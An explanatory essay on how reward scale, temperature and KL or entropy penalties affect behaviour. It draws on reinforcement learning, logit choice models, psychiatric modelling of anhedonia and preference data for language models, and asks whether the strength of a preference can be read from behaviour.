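# Reward Scale, Temperature and the KL Penalty: When the Strength of a Preference Shows in Behaviour

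## Why the size of a reward usually means nothing

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical signal, the reward. The agent's designer chooses the numbers. For example, reaching the exit of a maze might earn 1 point and everything else 0, but the exit could equally be worth 10 points or 1,000. The reward scale is this free choice of unit, a positive factor c that multiplies all of the agent's rewards. If the agent simply maximises reward, the factor does not change the best way to act, so a reward of 1,000 is no evidence of a stronger preference than a reward of 1. The scale does matter when the agent's choices are noisy, or when it is penalised for departing from random or default behaviour, because its behaviour then depends on how large the reward differences are relative to the noise or the penalty.

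### Reward, policy and expected return

At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and passes to a new state, often partly by chance. Its policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since chance enters both through the environment and through the policy, the agent's objective is the average, or expected, return:

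J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J. Suppose that γ is 0.9 in the maze, and that a short route earns the single point after three steps of delay and a long route after five. The short route has a return of 0.9³, about 0.73, and the long route 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so the optimal policy takes the short route. If the exit is worth 10 points instead, the returns are about 7.3 and 5.9, and the optimal policy still takes the short route.

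Many researchers treat the reward as a statement of what the agent wants. They usually cite Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, according to which maximising expected cumulative reward captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what goals have to be like for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the result is that a reward function can express a preference ordering over outcomes exactly when the ordering satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of rational choice under risk, plus a fifth. It does not follow that the size of the reward measures how strongly the agent wants something.

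### Multiplying every reward by a positive number

Let J_c(π) be the expected return after every reward has grown by the factor c. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the factor comes out in front:

J_c(π) = E[cr₀ + γcr₁ + γ²cr₂ + …] = c · J(π)

Because c is positive, J_c(π) is at least J_c(π′) exactly when J(π) is at least J(π′), and the same policies come out on top.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives this proof in one sentence, using the linearity of expectation and the fact that a positive rescaling does not move a maximum. The same argument shows that the whole ranking of policies stays the same, not just the best one, so an agent that can only carry out some of them (because its neural network is small, for instance) still has the same best choice. The factor c must be positive, because a negative factor reverses the ranking and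 a factor of zero makes all policies equally good.

The same paper also allows adding a constant to all rewards, but this can change the optimal policy when episodes vary in length. If every policy runs for the same number of steps, or for ever, the constant adds the same amount to each return and doesn't affect which policy is best. But in a maze where the episode ends at the exit, an agent that loses a point per step does best to leave quickly. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the agent gains a point per step and does best to stay inside. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never causes this problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses positive scaling alongside potential shaping, a subtler change that also preserves the optimal policies. Potential shaping assigns each state a number, which the agent gains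 on entering the state and loses on leaving it.

The relative sizes of the differences between rewards do affect behaviour. Take three outcomes with rewards 0, 7 and 10. An expected-reward maximiser is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. We can infer from its choices among gambles that the gap from worst to middle is seven tenths of the gap from worst to best. We can't infer the unit, because multiplying all the rewards by 100 leaves those choices unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for sequential tasks: an agent's preferences among lotteries over whole trajectories determine its reward function only up to positive scaling, a restricted kind of potential shaping, and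 the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach. So it makes sense to say that one maximiser prefers A to B more strongly than B to C, but a maximiser with rewards 0, 7 and 10 has the same preferences among gambles as one with rewards 0, 700 and 1,000.

The theorem applies to the best policy, not to how a learning algorithm finds it. Making rewards a thousand times larger can produce far larger updates to a neural network, and stable training may become unstable. This matters to engineers, but it results from the training procedure and its settings.

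### Entropy, KL divergence and temperature

The scale of a reward affects behaviour only if the objective or the choice rule includes something that does not grow with the reward, usually a temperature or a KL penalty.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution p over actions a,

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

With two options, the entropy is zero when one is certain and highest when each has probability one half. The maximum is log 2, which is about 0.693 nats (using natural logarithms) or 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2).

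The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

KL(p ‖ q) is zero only when p and q are identical, and it becomes large when p puts much weight on actions that are rare under q. Exchanging p and q generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When q gives all n options the same probability, KL(p ‖ q) equals log n − H(p). An entropy bonus is therefore equivalent, up to a constant, to a penalty for departing from uniformly random choice. Language model training normally uses a more informative q, called the reference model. This is a fixed policy, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning.

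The agent maximises expected reward plus τ times the entropy, or expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ is the temperature. In models of noisy choice, τ is the size of the noise. Papers also write α, β or 1/β for the temperature, so it is easy to mistake a high temperature for a low one. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which presents an algorithm for control tasks such as simulated walking, describes the temperature as setting the importance of entropy relative to reward. It also notes that as the temperature goes to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary one of maximising expected reward alone.

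The two-line proof breaks here because multiplying the rewards by c scales only one of the objective's two terms. The objective becomes c times the expected reward plus τ times the entropy. Dividing it by c, which doesn't change the ranking of policies, gives the original expected reward plus τ/c times the entropy. Tripling every reward is therefore the same as cutting the temperature to a third. Haarnoja and colleagues drop the temperature from their formulas because they can always absorb it into the reward. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper on a four-legged robot, states in a footnote, "Reward scale is the reciprocal of temperature." This is right as long as one of the two stays fixed while the other changes.

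The behaviour that goes with an entropy term, and with a standard model of noisy choice, is the softmax or logit rule. It makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by τ:

π(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options b and makes the probabilities add up to one. In a task with many steps, the long-run value of an action takes the place of its immediate reward. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* describes the two extremes: at a high temperature the agent takes all actions about equally often, and as τ approaches zero it always takes the best one. The rule has an especially simple form for a pair of options. Their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, equal the reward gap divided by τ:

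log [π(a) / π(b)] = (r(a) − r(b)) / τ

### Two options with rewards 1 and 0

If an agent follows the softmax rule with τ = 1 and has two options, with rewards 1 and 0, it chooses the better one with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718/3.718, or 73.1%. Tripling the rewards to 3 and 0 raises this probability to e³/(e³ + 1), or 95.3%. Tripling the temperature as well makes the exponent 3/3 = 1, which returns the probability to 73.1%.

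| Rewards | τ | Gap divided by τ | Softmax agent takes the better option | Pure maximiser takes the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 100% |
| 3 and 0 | 1 | 3 | 95.3% | 100% |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 1 | 73.1% | 100% |
| 1 and 0 | 3 | 1/3 | 58.3% | 100% |

Only the gap between the rewards divided by τ matters. This reward-to-noise ratio has no units and stays the same when reward and temperature are multiplied by the same constant. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the corresponding observation for language models trained under a KL penalty, where multiplying the reward and the penalty's weight by the same constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the two-option case, the level of the rewards doesn't matter either, so rewards of 101 and 100 at τ = 1 again give 73.1%.

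Percentages are a poor guide to the ratio because, near 100%, they barely change even when the ratio changes a lot. Tripling the gap triples the log-odds. If the log-odds rise from 1 to 3, the odds rise from about 2.7 to 1 to about 20 to 1. Shares also differ from odds. *Exploration and Exploitation* gives a figure of about 14% for an action worth two less than another at a temperature of 1. This means the agent takes the worse action about 14 times for every hundred times it takes the better one, which is 11.9% of all choices.

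As its ratio grows, the softmax agent approaches the pure maximiser in the last column, and soon behaves almost identically. At a ratio of 10, it takes the worse option about once in 22,000 choices. Someone watching it for an afternoon could hardly tell a ratio of 10 from a ratio of 100, although the gap is ten times as large at 100.

### Why anyone wants to measure strength

Much of the interest in preference strength comes from moral philosophy. According to the desire-fulfilment theory of well-being, a life goes well for someone to the extent that they get what they want. On standard forms of the theory, they need not feel anything when a desire is fulfilled, or even know that it has been. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reports that most or all of the theory's defenders would agree that the stronger a desire is, the more its satisfaction benefits someone and the more its frustration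 harms them. If preferences count in proportion to their strength, we need to know how strong each one is, as well as how the options rank.

People can get some idea of how much is at stake for someone else by asking. *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* (Fischer and Sebo, 2023) describes a doctor with two patients, one with a severed artery and one with a papercut. The doctor could ask each to rate the pain from 1 to 10, or ask what each would pay to be rid of it. If they have equal resources and one would pay $100 while the other would pay $1, that is some evidence that the first has more at stake. An artificial agent's ratings are harder to trust, and it may not feel anything to rate.

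People disagree about whether an agent without feelings has interests. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports that some people think satisfying desires matters only for conscious beings, while others think it matters for non-conscious beings too. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) counts desire theories among the hypotheses worth taking seriously on which an AI system without consciousness could still matter morally. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) assumes the opposing view, sentientism, which holds that only beings with experiences that feel good or bad to them have moral standing. A sentientist can regard an unfeeling machine's reward-to-noise ratio as morally irrelevant, but on a desire theory that includes unfeeling agents, that ratio might be exactly the number we need, and behaviour is one of the few places to look for it. Fischer and Sebo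 point out that if welfare consists in motivational states such as desires, some of what determines it may be directly observable, though they think welfare is more likely to be a matter of experience.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, where a person is for some reason disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. A softmax agent that takes one option 95.3% of the time plainly has the disposition. But even if we accept a desire theory, we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the agent is also genuinely attracted to that option.

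### Three separate questions

Talk about strength of preference in such agents tends to run together three questions with different answers.

Reward scale does not affect the behaviour of a pure maximiser, but it does affect a softmax agent with a fixed temperature, as the move from 73.1% to 95.3% shows. For the softmax agent, the effect depends on whether τ stays fixed when the rewards change.

Skalse and colleagues show that an observer can learn more about the scale of a reward from a judge who makes mistakes than from one who never does. A flawless judge always picks the better of two courses of events, so its choices reveal only the order of preference. If the judge makes softmax errors, its choices also reveal the sizes of the differences, because near-ties produce more mistakes than clear cases. This result requires unlimited data and a known temperature, and it depends heavily on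 the exact form of the noise. Rewards of 1 and 0 at τ = 1 lead the judge to pick the better option 73.1% of the time, and so do rewards of 3 and 0 at τ = 3. An observer who does not know τ therefore cannot tell the two cases apart, even though scale affects behaviour when τ is fixed.

Even a correctly measured reward-to-noise ratio may depend partly on someone other than the agent. A language model, for example, has a decoding temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens its output probabilities when it produces text, without changing its weights. If a model chooses the first of two outputs 73.1% of the time at a temperature of 1, a user who raises the temperature to 3 reduces that to 58.3%. One could say that the model now prefers the first output less strongly, or that its preference is the same and the user has added noise. The choice frequencies fit both descriptions equally well.

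## Logit choice models and the size of the error term

Economists and psychologists dealt with this ambiguity long before anyone trained a language model, because people choose inconsistently too. Someone who faces the same two lunches on ten days may take the soup on seven of them and the sandwich on three. Random utility models explain this by splitting the utility of each option into two parts:

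U(a) = V(a) + ε(a)

The systematic part, V(a), corresponds to reward and stays the same from day to day, while the error, ε(a), varies with each choice. The person always chooses the option with the higher total, so they choose the sandwich on days when its error exceeds the soup's by more than the soup's advantage in V.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced models of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed errors. In 1959, Duncan Luce instead assumed that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. He showed that each option then has a positive weight and is chosen with probability proportional to it. The assumption is unrealistic when one option nearly duplicates another, and such duplicates also cause trouble in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Daniel McFadden combined the two ideas in 1974. In his multinomial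 logit model, V depends on measurable attributes such as price and travel time, and the errors follow a distribution that leads to Luce's rule.

### From Gumbel errors to the softmax rule

That distribution is the Gumbel distribution, also called the type I extreme value distribution. It looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and the probability that an error falls below x is exp(−e^(−x/τ)). The temperature τ sets the size of the errors, whose standard deviation is about 1.28τ.

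Suppose that the total utility of option a turns out to be u. Option a wins if every other option falls below u. For option b this means that ε(b) is less than u − V(b), which has probability

exp(−e^(V(b)/τ) · e^(−u/τ))

The errors are independent, so these probabilities multiply. We then multiply by the density of a's own utility at u, which is

(1/τ) · e^(V(a)/τ) · e^(−u/τ) · exp(−e^(V(a)/τ) · e^(−u/τ))

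The exponents add up across all the options, including a itself. If S stands for the sum of e^(V(b)/τ) over all options, the product is

(1/τ) · e^(V(a)/τ) · e^(−u/τ) · exp(−S · e^(−u/τ))

It remains to add this up over all possible values of u. Substituting z = e^(−u/τ) turns the integral into e^(V(a)/τ) times the integral of e^(−Sz) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. The probability of choosing a is therefore

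P(a) = e^(V(a)/τ) / Σ_b e^(V(b)/τ)

This is the softmax rule, so an observer who can't see the errors can't tell an agent that always takes the option with the highest utility at that moment from a softmax chooser.

The result depends on the errors having a Gumbel distribution, but only slightly when the options are close in value. With V at 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the better option wins 73.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% under normal errors of the same variance. The relative difference in mistake rates is larger when one option is much better. At a gap of 5, Gumbel errors produce a mistake in 0.67% of choices and normal errors in 0.29%, so an analyst who infers large gaps from rare mistakes gets quite different answers from the two models.

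### Choices reveal the utilities only relative to the error

In practice the analyst writes V as a weighted sum of attributes and estimates the weights, or coefficients, from what people choose. Since choices depend only on V/τ, they can't reveal the coefficients and τ separately. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, describe the standard way out, which is to fix the size of the error at 1 by convention. A coefficient in a published logit model is therefore a coefficient divided by τ, whether or not the publication mentions it. (Choice modellers usually call 1/τ the "scale", so in their papers a person with a high scale is one who chooses with little noise.)

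Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out in 1993 that if two groups have the same tastes but different error variances, an analyst who fits the model to each group separately will get two different sets of coefficients. For example, the groups might be commuters who value money and time identically and are choosing between a slow train and one that saves ten minutes but costs a dollar more.

| | Group A | Group B |
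|---|---|---|
| True weight on a dollar of cost | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| True weight on a minute of travel | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| τ | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated weight on a dollar | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Estimated weight on a minute | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Share taking the fast train | 62.2% | 56.2% |
| Willingness to pay per minute saved | $0.20 | $0.20 |

Group A's fare coefficient is twice as large as group B's, but this doesn't show that group A minds the fare twice as much, because each coefficient also depends on the group's noise, τ. Willingness to pay, in the last row, can be compared across groups because it is the ratio of two coefficients and τ cancels. So we can use a logit model to estimate how much someone values a minute in dollars, but not how much they value minutes or dollars in units that don't depend on their noise.

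More noise shrinks all the coefficients by the same proportion, so analysts can check whether two groups differ only in noise. They fit the groups separately, then together with shared coefficients and one free factor that rescales them for the second group. If the joint model fits about as well, they conclude that the groups have the same tastes and that only the noise differs.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, show how this check can mislead. In one example, 318 survey respondents chose between packages of conservation measures meant to make up for a project's ecological damage. Davis and colleagues separated the 68 who appeared to have answered at random from the other 250. Random choosers have coefficients of about zero, so an analyst can shrink the coefficients of the 250 almost to zero, find that they fit the 68 well enough, and wrongly conclude that both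 groups have the same preferences. Davis and colleagues made the split after the fact to illustrate the problem, so the example isn't evidence of how common the mistake is. They recommend that analysts always report each group's rescaled coefficients, which would show here that the 68 had expressed no clear preference.

### Caring more or choosing less randomly

People also differ within a group. A mixed logit model deals with this by giving each person their own coefficients, which the analyst assumes to follow some distribution in the population, usually a normal one. Louviere and several co-authors argued that much of this variation is really a single factor, which raises or lowers all of a person's coefficients together. Fiebig and colleagues built a model with room for both kinds of difference. In its simpler form, person n has the coefficients

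β_n = σ_n β + η_n

where β holds the average coefficients, η_n holds the person's own departures from them, and σ_n is a positive factor that multiplies the averages. If η_n is zero for everyone, people differ only in the factor. This saves a great many parameters. With ten attributes, a mixed logit that lets all the coefficients vary together needs 55 variances and covariances, while the pure scale model needs one number for the spread of σ_n.

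Fiebig and colleagues fitted the competing models to ten data sets in which people made hypothetical choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. On two statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters, a model with the scale factor beat the ordinary mixed logit on all ten. The full model came first on seven and the pure scale model on three. On a third, more lenient criterion, the mixed logit did slightly better on the two charge card data sets. The scale factor improved the fit most in the four data sets on medical decisions and mobile phones, and Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that it matters more when the options are complicated. The models that include it also account better for unusual respondents who either follow a single attribute almost regardless of the others or answer almost at random.

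A person with a high σ_n may choose more consistently than others, or may have ordinary noise and care more about everything. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are observationally equivalent. According to Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, those who use the model often say that it separates differences in preference from differences in noise, and Davis and colleagues say this of a related model, which sorts people into classes by their tastes and by how erratic their choices are. Hess and Train reject both claims. A weaker claim, that the data can distinguish a common factor from all the other reasons why people's coefficients might rise and fall together, is also in dispute.

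In 2012, Hess and Rose argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the data can't separate differences in scale from differences in coefficients. A mixed logit whose coefficients may be freely correlated already allows for a factor common to all of them, because such a factor is just one pattern of correlation. Adding σ_n explicitly changes the shape of the distribution. Normal coefficients multiplied by a lognormal factor have fatter tails, so the model can accommodate people with extreme coefficients. Hess and Rose attribute the better fit to this extra flexibility. If all the coefficients are already jointly lognormal, multiplying them by a lognormal factor gives another lognormal distribution, and we can't tell from the data whether the factor is there.

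In Hess and Train's example of energy-efficient appliances, some buyers respond strongly to both rebates and cheap loans, which produces a positive correlation between the two coefficients. Others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, which produces a negative correlation. If some buyers' choices are also noisier than others', that adds a further positive correlation. An analyst who estimates a correlation of 0.3 can't tell how much of it comes from noise. Most applications of Fiebig and colleagues' model have a single correlation parameter, whereas a fully correlated mixed logit with ten coefficients would have 45. That single parameter absorbs correlation from any source.

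This objection seems right, and the evidence from the ten data sets doesn't answer it. Fiebig and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data, and in one test its average estimate of the spread of the scale factor was 0.891, against a true value of 0.890. But they generated the data from their own model, so the test shows that the method works if its assumptions hold, and Hess and Train dispute those assumptions. An analyst could compare the restricted model with a fully correlated one that uses the same distributions for the individual coefficients. At best, according to Hess and Train, the analyst could then say that the data don't rule out scale as the only source of correlation, and even that might only mean there were too few data.

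Further information can help, and Hess and Rose exempt models that tie the scale factor to something observable, such as a characteristic of the respondent or the choice task, and models that estimate it partly from separate measurements. Both kinds of model depend on an assumption that the analyst has to defend. For example, if tired people have smaller coefficients, we have to assume that tiredness makes their choices more random rather than weakening their preferences.

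### Reward sensitivity and noise in depression

Researchers who use reinforcement learning models to study psychiatric disorders have the same problem. Anhedonia, a common symptom of depression, is a reduced ability to feel pleasure or a weaker reaction to pleasant things. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) reanalysed six data sets, with 392 sessions from 313 participants, to find out whether people with anhedonia value rewards less or learn from them more slowly.

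All the participants had done versions of one task. On each trial they saw a cartoon face without a mouth, then a long or short mouth for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key to report which it was. In most of the studies the two mouths measured 13 and 11.5 millimetres, so participants were often unsure. Correct reports of one mouth earned money 75% of the time and correct reports of the other only 30% of the time, but nobody told the participants this. Someone who responds to rewards will gradually start to favour the better-paid answer when unsure.

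Huys and colleagues modelled the learning with a value Q for each answer, which moves after every trial towards the reward just received:

new Q = Q + k(ρr − Q)

Here r is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, k is the learning rate, and ρ is reward sensitivity, or how much the reward is worth to that person. A softmax rule turns the values into choices. Lowering either k or ρ weakens the bias towards the more rewarded answer, but ρ affects the bias's final size and k affects how fast it reaches that size.

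Among the 255 participants with complete questionnaires, higher anhedonic depression scores were associated with a lower ρ (p = 0.005 after correction for eight comparisons), but not significantly with k. The group comparisons were less clear. For people with current depression, a model with a group difference in ρ accounted for the data much better than one with a difference in k, but neither did much better than a model with no group difference.

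The softmax rule in this analysis has no temperature. Most models of learning include one, usually written as its inverse, 1/τ, and Huys and colleagues point out that it could substitute exactly for ρ. This is because choices depend on Q/τ, and Q grows in proportion to ρ if its starting value does too. A participant with ρ = 2 and τ = 2 therefore develops the same bias at the same speed as one with ρ = 1 and τ = 1. The model also contains a weight for following the instructions, which the fit can adjust in the same way. So this task can't show whether a patient with a low fitted ρ cares little about money or cares as much as ever but chooses more erratically. The study does give some reason to think that anhedonia goes with a low ratio of ρ to τ more than with slow learning. Huys and colleagues suggest looking at the brain to separate ρ from τ, since some researchers have linked random exploration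 to noradrenaline.

Even that finding is uncertain. In the 2021 study *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, depressed participants with more anhedonia had a lower learning rate and a higher sensitivity to outcomes, the reverse of what Huys and colleagues found. These associations disappeared when the analysis included people without depression. In 2026, *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* still described the link between self-reported anhedonia and reward behaviour as unclear. Because the parameters can have partly similar effects on choices, it isn't surprising that studies with different tasks and models disagree about which parameters anhedonia affects.

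### What response times add

Inferring that the option someone chooses more often has the higher V also depends on an assumption about the errors. Suppose that the utility of x exceeds that of y by 1 on 70% of occasions and is 4 lower on the other 30%. On average y is better by 0.5, yet the person chooses x 70% of the time. Independent Gumbel errors of equal size rule this out, because the difference between two of them is symmetric, but someone who sees only the choices cannot check that symmetry. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) propose using the time people take to decide.

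People usually decide faster when the options differ more. Psychologists have found this even when they ask people which of two numbers is larger. In the example, the choices of y would all be quick, because they come from differences of 4, and the choices of x would be slow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if someone takes x with a probability p above one half, and their choices of y are not too much faster than their choices of x, then x has at least as high a systematic utility as y, whatever the shape of the noise. The exact condition is that the share of y choices made by any given time never exceeds p/(1 − p) times the share of x choices made by then. The example fails this condition, because at some moment the person has made all of their y choices and none of their x choices, so the analyst would rightly draw no conclusion.

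Another of their theorems shows how to compare the size of the gap across pairs of options. Assume that the noise is symmetric and that z is better than x by v on average. The person picks x when the momentary difference falls below zero, which happens with probability 1 − p. By symmetry, the difference rises above 2v with the same probability. A share (1 − p)/p of the z choices therefore comes from differences above 2v, and these are the fastest z choices. The time by which that share is complete is the time a choice takes when the difference is exactly 2v. If this time is shorter for one pair of options than for another, the gap is larger in the first pair.

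Response times can correct a mistaken inference from choice frequencies. Suppose that z is better than x by 1 with τ = 0.5, and better than y by 2 with τ = 2. The person chooses z over x 88.1% of the time and z over y only 73.1% of the time. An analyst who assumes equal noise in the two pairs will conclude that y is closer to z than x is, and so that the person prefers y to x. The relevant response times are those for a difference of 2 in the first pair and 4 in the second. The second time is shorter, so y is further from z and the person prefers x.

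Within one person, response times can distinguish a large utility gap from a small amount of noise, at least well enough to rank the gaps. They don't fix a unit of utility, because we could double all the utilities and errors and assume that each doubled difference takes as long to decide as the original did. To compare two people, we would also have to assume that equal differences take both of them equally long. The method only works if the chooser slows down near a tie. A program that samples from a softmax distribution doesn't, since it takes as long over an even choice as over an obvious one.

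If the noise has the same distribution in every pair, the response times and choice frequencies for z against x and z against y are enough to predict how often the person will choose x over y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report "remarkable prediction accuracy" with this method. Their first condition also holds in any data that a logit or probit model generates, and in data from the drift-diffusion models that psychologists use, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. An analyst who believes in one of these models therefore loses nothing by using the condition.

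### Asking what an improvement is worth

One can also ask people directly how much is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, do this for the human judgments that developers use to train language models. Usually, a human labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then converts many such picks into numerical scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit rule for pairs.

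Whitfill and Slocum first prove that the picks alone aren't enough to determine which model a developer wants. Two developers might agree on which answer is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their data sets would be identical, because their picks, like those of the flawless judge in the previous section, reveal only an order. If the two want different models, no training method that relies only on these data can satisfy both.

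A logit model infers a larger gap between two answers from a more lopsided split of choices, but the split also depends on how noisy the choices are. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two comparisons. In one, the worse answer differs from the better one only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, the worse answer gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Labellers would reject the worse answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. The spelling mistake hardly matters, but nobody overlooks it, so the gap is small and the noise is even smaller. Preference data sets also tend to contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, so the analyst usually can't observe how often labellers choose one answer over the other.

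They therefore asked five labellers to pick the better answer and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. This produced over 25,000 judgments. The payments were hypothetical. On a small set of overlapping items, the labellers agreed only about 67% of the time. They reported that each item took 6–10% longer than just picking the better answer.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the stated amounts and another on the picks, and compared how well each predicted stated amounts that neither had seen. The first model's squared error was 55.92% smaller. This shows that the amounts aren't pure noise and that the logit model doesn't recover them from the picks. It doesn't show that the amounts measure strength of preference correctly, because the test data were also stated amounts, which only the first model was trained on. If labellers consistently overstated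 what they would pay for good spelling, a model that learned to overstate it too would score better.

They also argue that the stated amounts have a more peaked distribution than the logistic one they think the Bradley–Terry model implies. This is weak evidence against the model, which assumes a logistic error in each comparison but doesn't restrict how the gaps vary across pairs.

A smaller experiment provides a more independent test because it compares the methods with labellers' overall judgments of which model was better, rather than with more prices. However, the same labellers gave both the prices and the judgments. The models in each pair gave different answers to only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to make an overall judgment. The method that used stated amounts favoured a model at least as good as the alternative in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for the method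 that used picks.

Money provides a common unit for one labeller's answers to different prompts if each extra dollar is worth the same to that labeller, which Whitfill and Slocum assume. To combine answers from different labellers, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This stops a labeller who names large sums from dominating the data, but if one labeller really cares twice as much as another about every improvement, it also removes that difference.

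## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the designer deliberately makes the agent's choices random by adding τ to its reward for every nat of entropy in them. In a logit model, the randomness comes instead from an error that the analyst cannot see. The two produce the same behaviour for a single choice, but they differ over several steps because the maximum-entropy agent also plans for the entropy bonus it can receive later. Multiplying the rewards can then change which action the agent favours as well as how reliably it takes that action.

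### The softmax rule as an optimum

Suppose the agent makes one choice among options with rewards r(a). It looks for the probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a) r(a) + τ H(p)

Let Z be the sum of exp(r(b)/τ) over all options b, so that the softmax policy is π(a) = exp(r(a)/τ)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = τ log π(a) + τ log Z. If we put this in place of r(a), the objective becomes

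τ log Z + τ Σ p(a) log π(a) − τ Σ p(a) log p(a) = τ log Z − τ KL(p ‖ π)

The agent cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals π. The softmax policy is therefore the only optimal policy, and its score is τ log Z.

With rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, an agent that always takes the better option scores 1. An agent that tosses a coin scores 0.5 in reward and 0.693 in entropy, or 1.193. The softmax agent takes the better option 73.1% of the time and scores 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313, which is log(e + 1). Choosing the worse option the other 26.9% of the time raises the agent's score on its own objective, because it loses 0.269 of reward but gains 0.582 of entropy.

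### Planning for future entropy

In a task with many steps, the agent faces a problem of this kind in every state. It has to count what happens afterwards as well, so the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s replaces the immediate reward:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ)

Here s′ is the next state, and V is the soft value function, which is the score τ log Z from the single choice with Q in place of r. An ordinary maximiser would set V(s) to the highest Q available in s. The soft value is at least that high, and with n actions it can be up to τ log n higher, a limit it reaches when all n are equally good. A state with many good ways to continue therefore has a higher soft value than a state with only one.

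The first two equations define Q and V in terms of each other, so they are usually solved by starting from a guess and applying them repeatedly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this works when the policy is fixed and γ is below 1 because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to a single solution. The same argument applies to the optimal policy, because the log-sum-exp formula for V never enlarges the largest difference between two sets of Q-values.

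As in a single choice, multiplying every reward and τ by the same constant leaves the policy unchanged, because every Q and V scales by the same factor. Liu, Gu and Liu (2020), in *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization*, conclude that the ratio of temperature to reward scale determines how much the agent explores.

If the rewards grow while the temperature τ stays fixed, the soft value V does not grow in proportion, because part of it is entropy. The gap between two Q-values can therefore shrink or even change sign, so the ratio of reward scale to temperature can affect which action the policy favours.

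### Scale can reverse a choice

Suppose an agent chooses between two paths. Path A gives a reward of 1 and then has a single continuation. Path B gives no reward and then has ten continuations. None of the continuations gives any reward, and there is no discounting. The ten continuations make path B worth τ log 10, or 2.30τ. At τ = 1, path A is worth 1 and path B is worth 2.30, so the agent takes path A only 21% of the time. If all rewards are five times as large, path A is worth 5 and path B is still worth 2.30, so the agent takes path A 94% of the time.

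| Reward on path A (τ = 1) | Value of path A | Value of path B | Agent takes path A | Pure maximiser takes path A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 21.4% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.30 | 42.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.30 | 66.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.30 | 93.7% | 100% |

In a one-step choice, the better option's share starts above one half and rises with the reward scale. Here path A's share starts below one half and crosses it only when the reward on path A reaches 2.30, because the log-odds of path A are the reward gap divided by τ, minus log 10. An observer who sees path A's 21.4% share and knows that τ is 1, but treats the choice as a single step, will infer that path B pays 1.30 more than path A, when it actually pays 1 less.

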